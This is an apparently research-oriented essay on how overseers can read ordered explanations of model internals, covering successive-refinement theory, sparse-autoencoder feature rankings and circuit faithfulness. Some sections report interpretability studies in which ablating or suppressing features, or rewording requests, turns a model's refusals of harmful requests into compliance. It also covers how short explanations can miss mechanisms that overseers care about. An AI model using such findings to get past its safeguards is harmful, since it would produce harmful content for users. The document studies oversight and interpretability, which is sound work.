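Charvin and colleagues ran the test on randomly generated problems with three states and three answers. Refinement usually failed when the longer explanation used only two distinct messages, because the two corresponding points span only a line, and the best points moved along a curve as the budget grew. Refinement often succeeded once the budget allowed a third message, because three points span a triangle that can contain the earlier points.

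The failures were small. To measure them, Charvin and colleagues took the information about the state that the short explanation contains and the long one lacks,

$$\min\; I(X;T_1\,|\,T_2),$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two explanations. They divided this by the total information that both explanations contain. The largest ratio at any pair of budgets was typically around 1%, and it never exceeded 5.4%. It also didn't seem to grow with the size of the problem, although the largest had only 20 states and 10 answers, which is tiny compared with a language model. Charvin and colleagues know of no formula that converts this ratio into extra bits to read.

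### Two questions

The situation is worse when overseers ask different questions. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017), in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, consider a state with two independent parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one question about each. Let $U$ be an explanation written for the question about $X_1$. The information in it splits into

$$I(X;U) = I(X_1;U) + I(X_2;U\,|\,X_1).$$

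Only the first term helps to answer the question, so the second term is zero in the shortest explanation that gives the required information. Because the two parts are independent, this explanation contains no information about $X_2$, so it would not help an overseer answer a question about $X_2$.

Suppose one overseer wants to know whether the model represents a text as French, and another whether it represents the situation as a test. If the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, each overseer needs only one bit. But a shared list has to put one answer first, so the overseer whose answer comes second has to read two bits.

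Some pairs of questions can share a list without loss. Yang and colleagues prove this for the case where both answers are noisy versions of the same fair yes-or-no variable. The best explanation for either question is the variable itself with some errors mixed in, so adding more errors to the longer explanation gives the shorter one. The same is true of noisy versions of one Gaussian variable. Whether two questions can share a list therefore depends on whether they rely on the same thing inside the model.

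Questions about correlated variables fall in between. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues study two correlated Gaussian variables, each with its own limit on squared error. They make the first message as short as its error limits allow. The loss is the number of extra bits the two messages need together, compared with a single message designed for the final limits.

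If the limits are loose, the best message describes a single mixture of the two numbers, with weights that depend on how accurately the reader needs to know each one. A reader who later wants both numbers more accurately, but with the same relative emphasis, can extend the first message without loss. If the emphasis shifts from one number to the other, part of the first message may be wasted because it described the wrong mixture.

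The largest loss found in a numerical search was 0.161 bits, with the correlation close to 1, though the true maximum could be higher. The search excluded cases where one error limit could be tightened without sending more bits. When the first message was only for a reader who wanted one number and the second was only for a reader who wanted the other, the loss reached 0.5 bits, again with the correlation close to 1.

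These losses apply to a reader who finishes both messages, so they don't measure the harm to someone who stops after the first. When the numbers are uncorrelated, this loss is zero because each number needs its own bits anyway, but an overseer with the other question learns nothing from the first message.

### Rankings by activation and frequency

Nobody can calculate the best bottleneck for a large language model, so auditors rank features by simpler scores. A score may measure how strongly or how often a feature is active, how much its activity differs between two conditions, or how much the model's behaviour changes when someone alters the feature. These scores can rank features from the same dictionary very differently.

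*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to rank features in models that control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The first ranks features by average activation over the whole task. The second uses average activation near key events, such as grasping or releasing an object. The third, event-aligned ranking, uses spikes, rises or falls in activation at the event instead of the average level. Jin and colleagues found events by picking out key points in the arm's path and grouping similar ones.

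They then set features to zero one at a time and measured how often the robot still completed its task. The table shows the average change in success rate over each ranking's top five features for OpenVLA, a model that normally succeeded 68% of the time.

| Ranking | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Event-aligned | −19.2 |
| Average activation near events | −4.2 |
| Average activation over the task | −4.5 |
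| Random active features | +0.7 |

The two lists ranked by average activation contained nearly the same features, but only 5% of those features were also in the event-aligned list. An overseer who read only the five most active features would therefore have missed almost all of the features that mattered most for success.

Event-aligned ranking had no such advantage on a second model, π0.5. Removing the features chosen by any of the three rankings lowered success by at most 2.8 points in the part that processes images and language, and by at least 81 points in the part that produces movements. Even on OpenVLA, removing the features chosen for one task's events did about as much damage to other tasks. The ranking apparently found important features that weren't specific to the event the overseer had asked about.

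Strong activation can mislead within a single input too. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a feature for despair that was most active on a patch of background floor in one image. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the image had caused it. An overseer who labelled the feature from its most active patches could misread it.

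Ranking by frequency has a different problem. The resulting list could be close to the best order or nearly the reverse of it, depending on how developers trained the SAE. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared 20 SAEs and found that rarely active features were more likely to affect the model's output in three of the four types of SAE. In the fourth type, TopK, frequently active features were more likely to do so. The paper attributes this exception to the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature is active to its average strength, and the paper's estimate of causal effect is sensitive to strength.

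### Rankings by contrast

Contrast is closer to an overseer's question because it compares the cases the overseer is worried about with the rest. The usual score is Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's average activations in the two groups divided by the feature's typical variation within a group.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used it to find out why GPT-2 fails at a simple language task. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly. Of 24,576 features, the one with the highest contrast had a label about cryptographic keys. It had a $d$ of 2.93 and was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes.

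The explanation was that "keys" has two meanings. Forty-five of the prompts were about giving someone "the keys", and the feature was barely active on the others. GPT-2 failed 42 of the 45 "keys" prompts (93%), compared with 7.5% of the rest. An overseer might naturally conclude that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the feature caused the failures by setting it to zero (ablation) and running the model again. If it did, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The cause could still be a group of features or an earlier layer.

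The top of the list was also unstable. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of prompts with five random seeds, the same feature came first only once, although the model always failed at least 75% of the "keys" prompts. This isn't surprising, because the top ten features in the original run all had a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93. Training the SAE also introduces instability. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), separate training runs on GPT-2 shared only 6.4% of their 50 most important features. Adding a penalty on activation size raised this to 94.9%.

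The audit also shows that a reader may gain little by continuing down such a list. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the top features and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Features used | Score |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.839 |
| Top 5 | 0.838 |
| Top 10 | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |

Features two to ten added nothing. They probably all responded to the same word, and ranking each feature separately gave them all high scores for the same information. The information bottleneck avoids this, because it values a second message $S$ by what it adds to the first message, $T$:

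$$I(Y;T,S) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;S\,|\,T).$$

An overseer could approximate this by choosing the best feature, then scoring the others only on the cases that feature leaves unexplained. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi did something similar by removing the "keys" prompts, the number of features with a statistically significant contrast fell from 146 to 5.

Overseers can also use a classifier's own mistakes as the contrast. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks each feature by how the classifier performed on the texts that activate it. The tool has the same weakness as the GPT-2 audit, because a feature that accompanies mistakes may not cause them. It also treats weak activations the same as strong ones, although weak ones tend to be noisier.

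### Rankings by causal effect

An overseer who wants to know what produces a behaviour can most directly rank features by how much the behaviour changes when each one changes. Ablating every feature takes too much compute, but the slope of the model's output with respect to a feature gives an estimate using much less. OpenAI's auditors ranked latents by estimated effect before reading the top 100.

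Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing activations generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. In their tests of whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output, the slope gave the right answer in 91 to 97% of cases with any effect. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the features' activations, was right in only 17 to 35%, worse than guessing. Features chosen by slope also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

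*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) combined rankings that take little compute with rankings that take more, to find features that language models rely on to refuse harmful requests. An AI judge sorted responses to about 86,000 prompts, and Swain and Dutta compared the refused prompts with the harmless ones. Ranking features by the difference in how often they were active favoured those that were common in both groups. When features were ranked by the difference in how strongly they were active, every feature in the top 50 for Gemma-2-2B had been active on at most three refused prompts and no harmless ones.

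Their own method first removed features that were rarely active on refusals or about equally active in both groups, then ablated the 50 with the highest contrast. On Gemma-2-2B, 47 of the 50 each turned at least a fifth of the tested refusals into compliance, and the other three changed none.

Contrast worked much better for finding candidate features than for ranking them. The table lists eight of the ten features with the largest effects on Gemma-2-2B, in order of contrast.

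| Feature | Contrast ($d$) | Refusals turned into compliance |
|---|---|---|
| L24/F483 | 0.397 | 81% |
| L23/F5917 | 0.252 | 75% |
| L25/F1373 | 0.152 | 76% |
| L24/F8376 | 0.114 | 74% |
| L17/F8783 | 0.061 | 79% |
| L24/F4792 | 0.044 | 66% |
| L23/F6853 | 0.039 | 70% |
| L9/F65 | 0.036 | 65% |

L17/F8783 ranked 41st of the 50 features by contrast, and L9/F65 ranked 49th. The last four features in the table were therefore all in the bottom ten, and an overseer who read only the top 40 would have missed them. Swain and Dutta conclude that contrast doesn't predict causal effect. That seems too strong, since the rankings by contrast and by causal effect mostly agree among these eight features, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

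L24/F483 also shows the risk of dismissing a feature because of its statistics. Swain and Dutta use it to show the weakness of ranking by frequency, because it was active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of harmless ones, at almost the same strength. Yet it had the largest effect of any feature in the table.

### Features that other features hold down

All these rankings can miss an important feature because it is inactive. About 99% of the features in Swain and Dutta's models are inactive on any given prompt. Most have nothing to respond to, but some match the model's current state and would be active if other features weren't pushing them below their threshold. Swain and Dutta call these suppressed features.

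Circuit diagrams usually leave out silenced features because the nodes are the features that were active before any intervention, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out. An overseer might see story-related features in the diagram but no sign that those features had silenced a safety feature.

Swain and Dutta score each feature $f$ by multiplying three quantities:

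$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\; z_\gamma(f)\; \text{SC}(f)$$

The drive, $z_\alpha$, measures how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activation, and the suppression, $z_\gamma$, measures how strongly active features push it down. Both are measured relative to the average for features that passed the ablation test. The last term, $\text{SC}$, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the feature is ablated.

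To see whether suppression happens in practice, they compared refused requests with reworded versions that the same model complied with. They tested ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models. Of the 30 features, 20 became less active on the reworded request, and suppression increased on 19 of those 20. The clearest case was a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, whose average activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9 while the suppression on it quadrupled.

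An intervention supports the causal claim. When Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and multiplied the activity of a feature's suppressors by eight, the feature's activation fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random active features changed only 5% of refusals. Reversing the suppression rarely brought a refusal back, probably because refusal depends on several features at once.

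The order depends on what the overseer asks. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, ablating one feature turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance, more than any other, but that feature became 16% more active on the reworded requests. It therefore ranks first for an overseer asking what refusal depends on, and near the bottom of the ten features for one asking what the rewording suppresses.

The score has two limitations. A feature with below-average drive and below-average suppression can still score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The method also considers only features that were active on at least ten refused prompts, so a safety feature that other features always suppress would never appear on the list. In Qwen3-8B, about 36,000 of 5.9 million features were active on at least one prompt, and only 3,015 met the ten-prompt requirement.

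### Problems nobody asked about

Ordering by question works only if overseers know what to ask. In Yang and colleagues' example, the best explanation for one question contains nothing about an independent question. An explanation written for a question about the first component of the earlier example would never reach the third, while a list in squared-error order would reach it after three bits.

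Reading further has some value beyond the original question. Charvin and colleagues point out that where refinement holds, the longer explanation supports decisions at least as good as the shorter one does, for any task and any measure of success. But both explanations may be useless for an unrelated task.

Jin and colleagues' robot study shows how a reasonable question can miss things. They defined events by the arm's motion, so their method can't detect an object slipping from the gripper if the arm keeps moving as before. Measuring only success would also have missed some effects. When they amplified one feature of π0.5, the robot lifted a bowl about 6 cm higher than usual and still completed all 30 trials. They had picked that feature at random rather than from a ranking.

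A broad question can still lead to a surprise. Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked only what distinguished failures from successes, and hadn't designed their prompts to test particular objects. The top label pointed them to "the keys" even though the feature was not the cause. But they could ask that question only because they knew which answers were wrong. If a model misbehaves in a way nobody has noticed, the bad cases get counted with the good ones, and comparing the groups may not reveal them.

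An overseer can use part of the budget on a known concern and the rest on a general list. In the three-component example, a reader with three bits who uses one on the third component cuts that component's error from 1 to 0.25 but raises the total error from 3 to 4.25. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is to be where the overseer expects it.

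## How much is lost by forcing explanations to nest

A single ordered list can be useful even if it isn't the best possible explanation at every budget. If the loss from nesting is always small, a developer can write one list regardless of how far each overseer will read. If the loss is large, overseers with different budgets need different explanations. Information theory limits the loss for every source, but the limit is too loose to show whether the loss is small for explanations as short as those overseers read.

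### The rates a sender can reach

Equitz and Cover's condition shows when nesting costs nothing, but not how much it costs otherwise. Rimoldi (1994), in *Successive refinement of information: characterization of the achievable rates*, worked out every combination of rates that a two-stage sender can reach. As before, $R_1$ is the number of bits per symbol in the first message, and $R_2$ is the total after both. The sender can reach these rates if there are reconstructions $\hat{X}_1$ and $\hat{X}_2$ that keep within the two error limits and satisfy

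$$R_1 \ge I(X;\hat{X}_1), \qquad R_2 \ge I(X;\hat{X}_1,\hat{X}_2).$$

Rimoldi's region collects the rates allowed by every possible choice of the two reconstructions. (Some later work, including *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding*, writes $R_2$ for the second message alone.)

The sender has to choose the coarse and refined reconstructions together. *Universal Random Coding for Successive Refinement of Individual Sequences* (2026) points out that a sender can't reach the whole region by picking an arbitrary coarse version that meets the first error limit and then designing the best follow-up to it. Similarly, if a developer writes a short explanation without considering the longer one, the short one may be a poor starting point.

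The sender can always transmit the best coarse description and then the best fine one in full, so the extra bits never exceed the length of the coarse description. In Equitz and Cover's three-symbol example, the coarse description takes only 0.02 bits per symbol, so the failure to nest adds at most that much.

### Half a bit per sample

*All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) proves that, for squared error, a sender never needs to lose more than half a bit per sample at either stage. This holds for any two error levels and for every source that draws its samples independently from one distribution.

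The half bit comes from replacing the best description with a noisy copy of the source. Suppose the best description, $\hat{X}$, has an average squared error of $D$. Let $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $D$. A reader who takes $Y$ at face value also has an error of $D$, and the information in $Y$ satisfies

$$I(X;Y) \;\le\; I(X;\hat{X}) + I(X;Y\,|\,\hat{X}) \;\le\; R(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{D+D}{D} \;=\; R(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

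The second inequality holds because someone who knows $\hat{X}$ lacks only the error, $X - \hat{X}$. The noisy copy reveals that error through noise as large as the error itself, so it adds at most half a bit. Noisy copies always nest, because adding more noise to the fine copy produces the coarse one. Both stages therefore stay within half a bit of the minimum, and the same reasoning works for more than two stages.

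A sender may prefer to have no rate loss at one stage and all of it at the other. Lastras and Berger also bounded the loss in these cases, and *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes* (Feng and Effros, 2003) tightened their bounds. The figures are in bits per sample.

| Requirement | Lastras and Berger | Feng and Effros |
|---|---|---|
| Share the loss | at most 0.5 at each stage | below 0.3802 at each stage |
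| No loss at the first stage | at most 1 at the second | below 0.7250 at the second |
| No loss at the second stage | at most 0.5 at the first, if the final error is small enough | below 1.1610 at the first, for any final error |

In the second row, a developer insists on the best possible short explanation. *Rate Loss of Network Source Codes* (Feng, 2002) extends that case to "greedy" codes with more than two stages.

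These bounds don't cover additive codes, which SAEs resemble. Feng and Effros give two bounds for these codes. One is useful mainly at low rates, and the other depends on the entropy of the source.

### The bound applied to a list of latents

Whether half a bit is a large loss depends on what counts as a sample. In the squared-error results, a sample is one number. Lastras-Montaño and Castelli (2004) state this explicitly for a related problem in *Near Sufficiency of Random Coding for Two Descriptions*, where the source emits one value at a time and the error is the squared difference between two values. Nayak and colleagues treat a whole vector as one sample, so their loss of 0.161 bits is for a pair of numbers.

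An activation in Gemma-2-2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers. The noisy-copy argument gives half a bit for each number, or 1,152 bits per token. Feng and Effros's constant would reduce this to about 876 bits if it also applies to each number in a vector.

Now suppose an overseer reads which 40 latents are active on a token, out of a dictionary of 65,536. Ignoring their order, this takes

$$\log_2\binom{65{,}536}{40} \approx 481 \text{ bits}.$$

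Stating each latent's strength with 7 bits would bring the total to 761 bits, so the guarantee allows a loss larger than the entire message. This comparison is new here, and it means an overseer can't use the half-bit theorem to judge whether a short nested list is any good. Starting again with a separate list gives a better limit, because an overseer who reads a 481-bit list and then a longer one wastes at most 481 bits.

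The theorem is more useful for long descriptions. At 16 bits per coordinate, an activation takes 36,864 bits, and a loss of 876 bits would add only 2.4%. The list of 40 latents uses only about 0.21 bits per coordinate, so the same loss would be large relative to its length.

The method behind the bound can also be especially wasteful at low rates. *Incremental Refinement using a Gaussian Test Channel* (Østergaard and Zamir, 2011) studies a source whose values are usually small but occasionally very large. As the large values become rarer, the ratio of the noisy copy's rate to the best possible rate grows without limit, although the difference never exceeds half a bit. SAE latents are also inactive most of the time, so a noisy copy would probably describe them poorly, but other nested descriptions may do much better.

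Measured losses have been far below the bound. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary SAE, and the failures that Charvin and colleagues found for the information bottleneck were typically around 1%. With feature hedging, however, a first latent chosen for the smallest budget can rule out an exact explanation at the next budget.

### Descriptions written without reference to each other

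Researchers usually label each latent without checking what the other labels already cover. Some repetition seems unavoidable, but theory suggests it can be slight when each description contains very little information. *Incremental Refinements and Multiple Descriptions with Feedback* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, separately encoded descriptions waste almost nothing as the rate of each one approaches zero. This holds, for example, for a Gaussian source with squared error and an exponential source with one-sided error.

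Østergaard and Zamir give formulas for a Gaussian source with variance 1. At each stage, the sender writes two descriptions independently of each other, although both take account of the earlier stages. The goal is to reduce the error to 0.1, which takes at least 1.66 bits. If every stage reduces the error by the same factor, the formulas give these totals:

| Stages | Total bits | Wasted bits |
|---|---|---|
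| 1 | 2.46 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 0.10 |

Short descriptions overlap less because each leaves most of the uncertainty for the next to reduce. This holds only if their errors are independent. Shorter labels would not have helped with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's top ten features, which probably all responded to the same word.

### Bit stealing

Developers often already have a long explanation that wasn't designed to be shortened. Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2003) study the equivalent problem in communications in *Stealing Bits from a Quantized Source*. When a network link is too busy to carry all of a compressed message, the equipment there has to shorten the message without access to the original data. They call this bit stealing because it removes bits from a code that wasn't designed to lose them.

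For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$, suppose the existing description has error $d_0$, the minimum for its length. Shortening it to $R$ bits per number gives an error of

$$d = d_0 + (\sigma^2 - d_0)\,2^{-2R}.$$

The first term is the error already in the long description, and the second is the error that shortening adds. With variance 1, the best two-bit description has an error of 0.0625. Shortening it to one bit raises the error to 0.297, whereas a one-bit description made from the original would have an error of 0.25. A description made from the original could reach 0.297 with only 0.88 bits, so not planning for the shortening wastes 0.12 bits.

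Cohen and colleagues prove that this loss is always less than half a bit per number in the Gaussian case, or equivalently that the error is less than twice the minimum. At high accuracy, the half-bit limit holds for a much wider range of sources. They conclude that almost all good codes are nearly refinable, even if they weren't designed to be.

A short version made this way can also come first in an ordered explanation. If a fixed rule derives the short version from the long one, the sender can transmit the short version and then only the bits needed to identify the long version among those with the same summary. The total is no longer than the original long description, so only readers who stop early lose anything. A developer could therefore write the full explanation first and derive the opening from it.

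Cohen and colleagues' method produces a new, shorter code, so that opening doesn't have to be part of the original text. With SAEs, this would be more like replacing several narrow latents with one broad latent than deleting the end of a list.

Repeated shortening does more harm. Re-encoding the two-bit description above at two bits, with an unrelated code each time, raises the error from 0.0625 to 0.121 and then to 0.176. A summary of a summary can lose accuracy in the same way, even when it is no shorter than the first summary.

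The reader also needs to know how the message has been altered. In another version of bit stealing, the equipment hides other data in the message without changing its length or code. If the hidden data replace the whole description, a reader who knows this ignores the message and has an error of 1, the same as reading nothing, while a reader who doesn't know treats the message as genuine and has an error of 1.94.

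### Choosing features one at a time

Bits are an awkward measure for an overseer who chooses whole features. Suppose a model gives ten strange answers, and three features each account for some of them:

- Feature A accounts for answers 1 to 6.
- Feature B accounts for answers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8.
- Feature C accounts for answers 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

The overseer wants to account for as many answers as possible.

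| Features read | A, B, C | B, C, A | Best set of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no list is best at both one feature and two. Starting with A gives 80% of the best result at two features. Starting with B, then C, gives 83% of the best result at one feature and matches the best result after that.

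The list A, B, C is greedy, meaning that each step adds the feature that accounts for the most new answers. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy list achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value if adding a feature never lowers the value and a feature's benefit never grows as the list gets longer. Values with the second property are called submodular. The number of answers accounted for is submodular, because the more answers a reader has already accounted for, the fewer a new feature can add.

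The proof tracks the gap between the greedy list and the best set of $k$ features. Adding all $k$ of those features to the current list would close the gap. Because the value is submodular, their separate benefits add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes a $1/k$ share of it. The greedy step does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k \le \tfrac{1}{e}$$

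of the best value. For two features this guarantees 75%, and the example achieves 80%. The greedy procedure doesn't need to know $k$ in advance, so the same list has this guarantee at every budget.

The guarantee fails when features interact. An earlier example had the value $3a + 4bc$, where $b$ and $c$ are useless apart. Suppose the 4 becomes 300. A list that starts with $a$ then has a value of 3 after two features, while the best pair has 300, and raising the 300 makes this gap arbitrarily large. A list that starts with $b$ or $c$ has no value to a reader with time for only one feature, while $a$ alone has a value of 3. Therefore, no guarantee that covers every budget can apply to all interacting features.

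Circuits probably contain many interactions of this kind. For example, an overseer who reads about only one of the two steps in Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks has little idea of how the model completes the task.

Bernstein, Disser and Gross studied a class of problems that includes some milder interactions. In this class, every set contains an item whose removal loses at most an equal share of the set's value (a fifth, for a set of five). They showed that a suitable list always achieves at least $1/2.618$, or 38%, of the best value at every size, and that no method can guarantee more than $1/2.18$, or 46%, for the whole class. In 2023, Disser, Klimm, Schewior and Weckbecker lowered that upper bound to $1/2.246$, or 45%. The pair $b$ and $c$ falls outside the class because removing either one loses all their value.

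A guarantee covers even this pair if the overseer can read somewhat more than the best explanation requires. The developer lists the best explanation of size 1, then the best of sizes 2, 4, 8 and so on, and marks where each one ends. A reader who wants the best explanation of a given size will finish one at least as good after reading at most four times that many items, provided that allowing more items never makes the best explanation worse. For example, a reader who wants the best five features finishes the set of eight after 15 features. The list may repeat features, which makes it longer than necessary. The developer would also have to find the best set of each size, and for a general neural network even one such search can be very hard.

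### Faithfulness curves

A faithfulness curve shows how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour as it grows. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured such curves for the small model GPT-2 on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The method scores every edge by its estimated effect and keeps the top $k$. Edges inside the circuit carry their normal values, and all the others carry values from a prompt with the names swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, faithfulness is

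$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal}) - Y(\text{swapped})}.$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the swapped prompt, and 1 means it matches the full model. Because every circuit comes from the same ranking, each one contains all the smaller ones. The curve therefore shows how well an ordered explanation scores at each circuit size.

Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 trained further on the same text. One had ordinary training, and the other also had adversarial training, which makes a model more robust to small, harmful changes in its inputs. Both completed at least 99% of the test prompts correctly. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges were in the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

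| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

An overseer who accepts 70% faithfulness would find the ordinary model simpler, while one who requires 95% would find the robust model eight times simpler. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the ties may hide smaller differences. Every robust model that qualified for the comparison showed the advantage at high faithfulness, which also appeared with a second collection of training text.

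The robust model needed fewer SAE features at every cut-off. It took 43 features instead of 48 to account for half of the total estimated effect, and 276 instead of 343 to account for 90% of it. An overseer comparing the two models at 70% faithfulness would therefore find that the robust model needs fewer features but more edges.

Researchers often reduce a faithfulness curve to the area under it, which hides such crossings. The ordinary model scored 0.87 and the robust model 0.60, because the ordinary model's curve rises earlier. The score also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If every edge counted equally, the robust model would score about 0.9, since its faithfulness reaches 95% after 2,000 of the 32,491 edges and presumably stays high. The published score must therefore give small circuits much more weight, which suits an overseer with little time but not one who needs high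 faithfulness.

MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, uses two area scores. The area under the faithfulness curve is higher when small circuits recover more of the behaviour. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is lower when circuits match the model more closely. The two scores can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. Leaving out components that work against the right answer makes a circuit better than the model at the task, which raises the first score but counts as a mismatch in the second. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of EAP-IG, the ranking method Elimadi used, has the best average performance on MIB.

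The loss from nesting depends on how much better a circuit designed for each size would be. Even a good area score doesn't show that this loss is small, because the curve evaluates only one list. Bayat Makou and colleagues made a comparison that comes closer to measuring it. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Their main method, ACDC, goes through the model's edges and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, which need not be contained in the circuit for a lower threshold.

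In the models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's top-ranked edges recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. An edge leaving a component is of little use if the list omits the edges that feed that component.

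This gap is much larger than the losses measured for SAEs, but nesting may account for only part of it. Some of it may arise because EAP-IG estimates effects from gradients, while ACDC measures them by changing the model's activations. A list that placed each edge after the edges it depends on might close much of the gap and still nest.

To choose circuit sizes, Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. They kept only the circuits that no other circuit beat on both size and faithfulness, then selected one for each model. The last column shows how far each circuit's predictions diverged from the model's, where 0 is a perfect match.

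| Model | Edges in the model | Edges in the circuit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | about 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | about 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | about 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | about 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | about 2,100 | 0.50 |

Moving one threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. But when a circuit found on words of one frequency was tested on words of another, moving the threshold changed how well it worked by at most 5.5 percentage points. An overseer could apparently read half as many edges and lose little on that measure.

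However, the edges counted have to be the same ones the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An overseer who reads only the selected edges would have a far less complete explanation than the measured accuracy suggests.

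Two circuits with different edges can also do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on words of different frequencies and got circuits that looked specialised, but each circuit also worked on the other words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A list that starts with the shared edges may therefore serve almost as well as any of the separate circuits, so a failure to nest edge by edge can make the loss look larger than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running a search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which would give a developer a sensible start to the list.

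## What the unread features contain

Even when nesting makes an ordered list almost no worse, an overseer who stops partway has to assume something about the rest. The rest may be detail that wouldn't change the overseer's judgement, but it may also include many weak features that add up to a strong effect, a second mechanism that backs up the one in the explanation, a concept too rare to have its own latent, or computation that doesn't appear in any latent.

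### Many small contributions

How much a short explanation leaves out depends on which outputs matter. Kervadec and colleagues tested ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on thousands of short Wikipedia passages. Their method starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the strongest edge that feeds the graph selected so far, so every selected edge has a path to the output. They compared the next-token probabilities from this partial graph with those from the full model.

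About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered the top 40 to 60% of the probability. Recovering more took about ten times as many edges, each of which made little difference. This suggests that many fairly independent paths each add a small amount. Even 0.1% is far more than a person could read, because a 100-token prompt gives a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer about 5 million edges.

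An overseer who only wants to know what the model will most likely write can treat most of those edges as detail, but one who is concerned about unlikely outputs can't. Suppose a model continues a prompt harmfully 1% of the time. A partial graph that never produces the harmful continuation, but is otherwise right, has an error of only 0.01 on Kervadec and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1.

Small contributions can also add up to a behaviour that overseers care about. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, studied refusal in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They defined the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average on harmful prompts that it answered. They ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched it, then set the top ones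 to zero and gave the model requests it had previously refused.

Removing a single top latent made the model give a harmful, coherent answer at most 4% of the time, and the average effect was below 0.2%. Removing hundreds together had a much larger effect. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Latents removed | Harmful, coherent answers | Coherent answers | MMLU |
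|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Top 800 | 15% | 100% | 69% |
| Top 1,600 | 22% | 100% | 67% |
| Top 3,200 | 9% | 31% | 66% |
| Random 1,600 | 1.5% | 99% | 67% |

An overseer who read the top twenty labels and tested each latent separately could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

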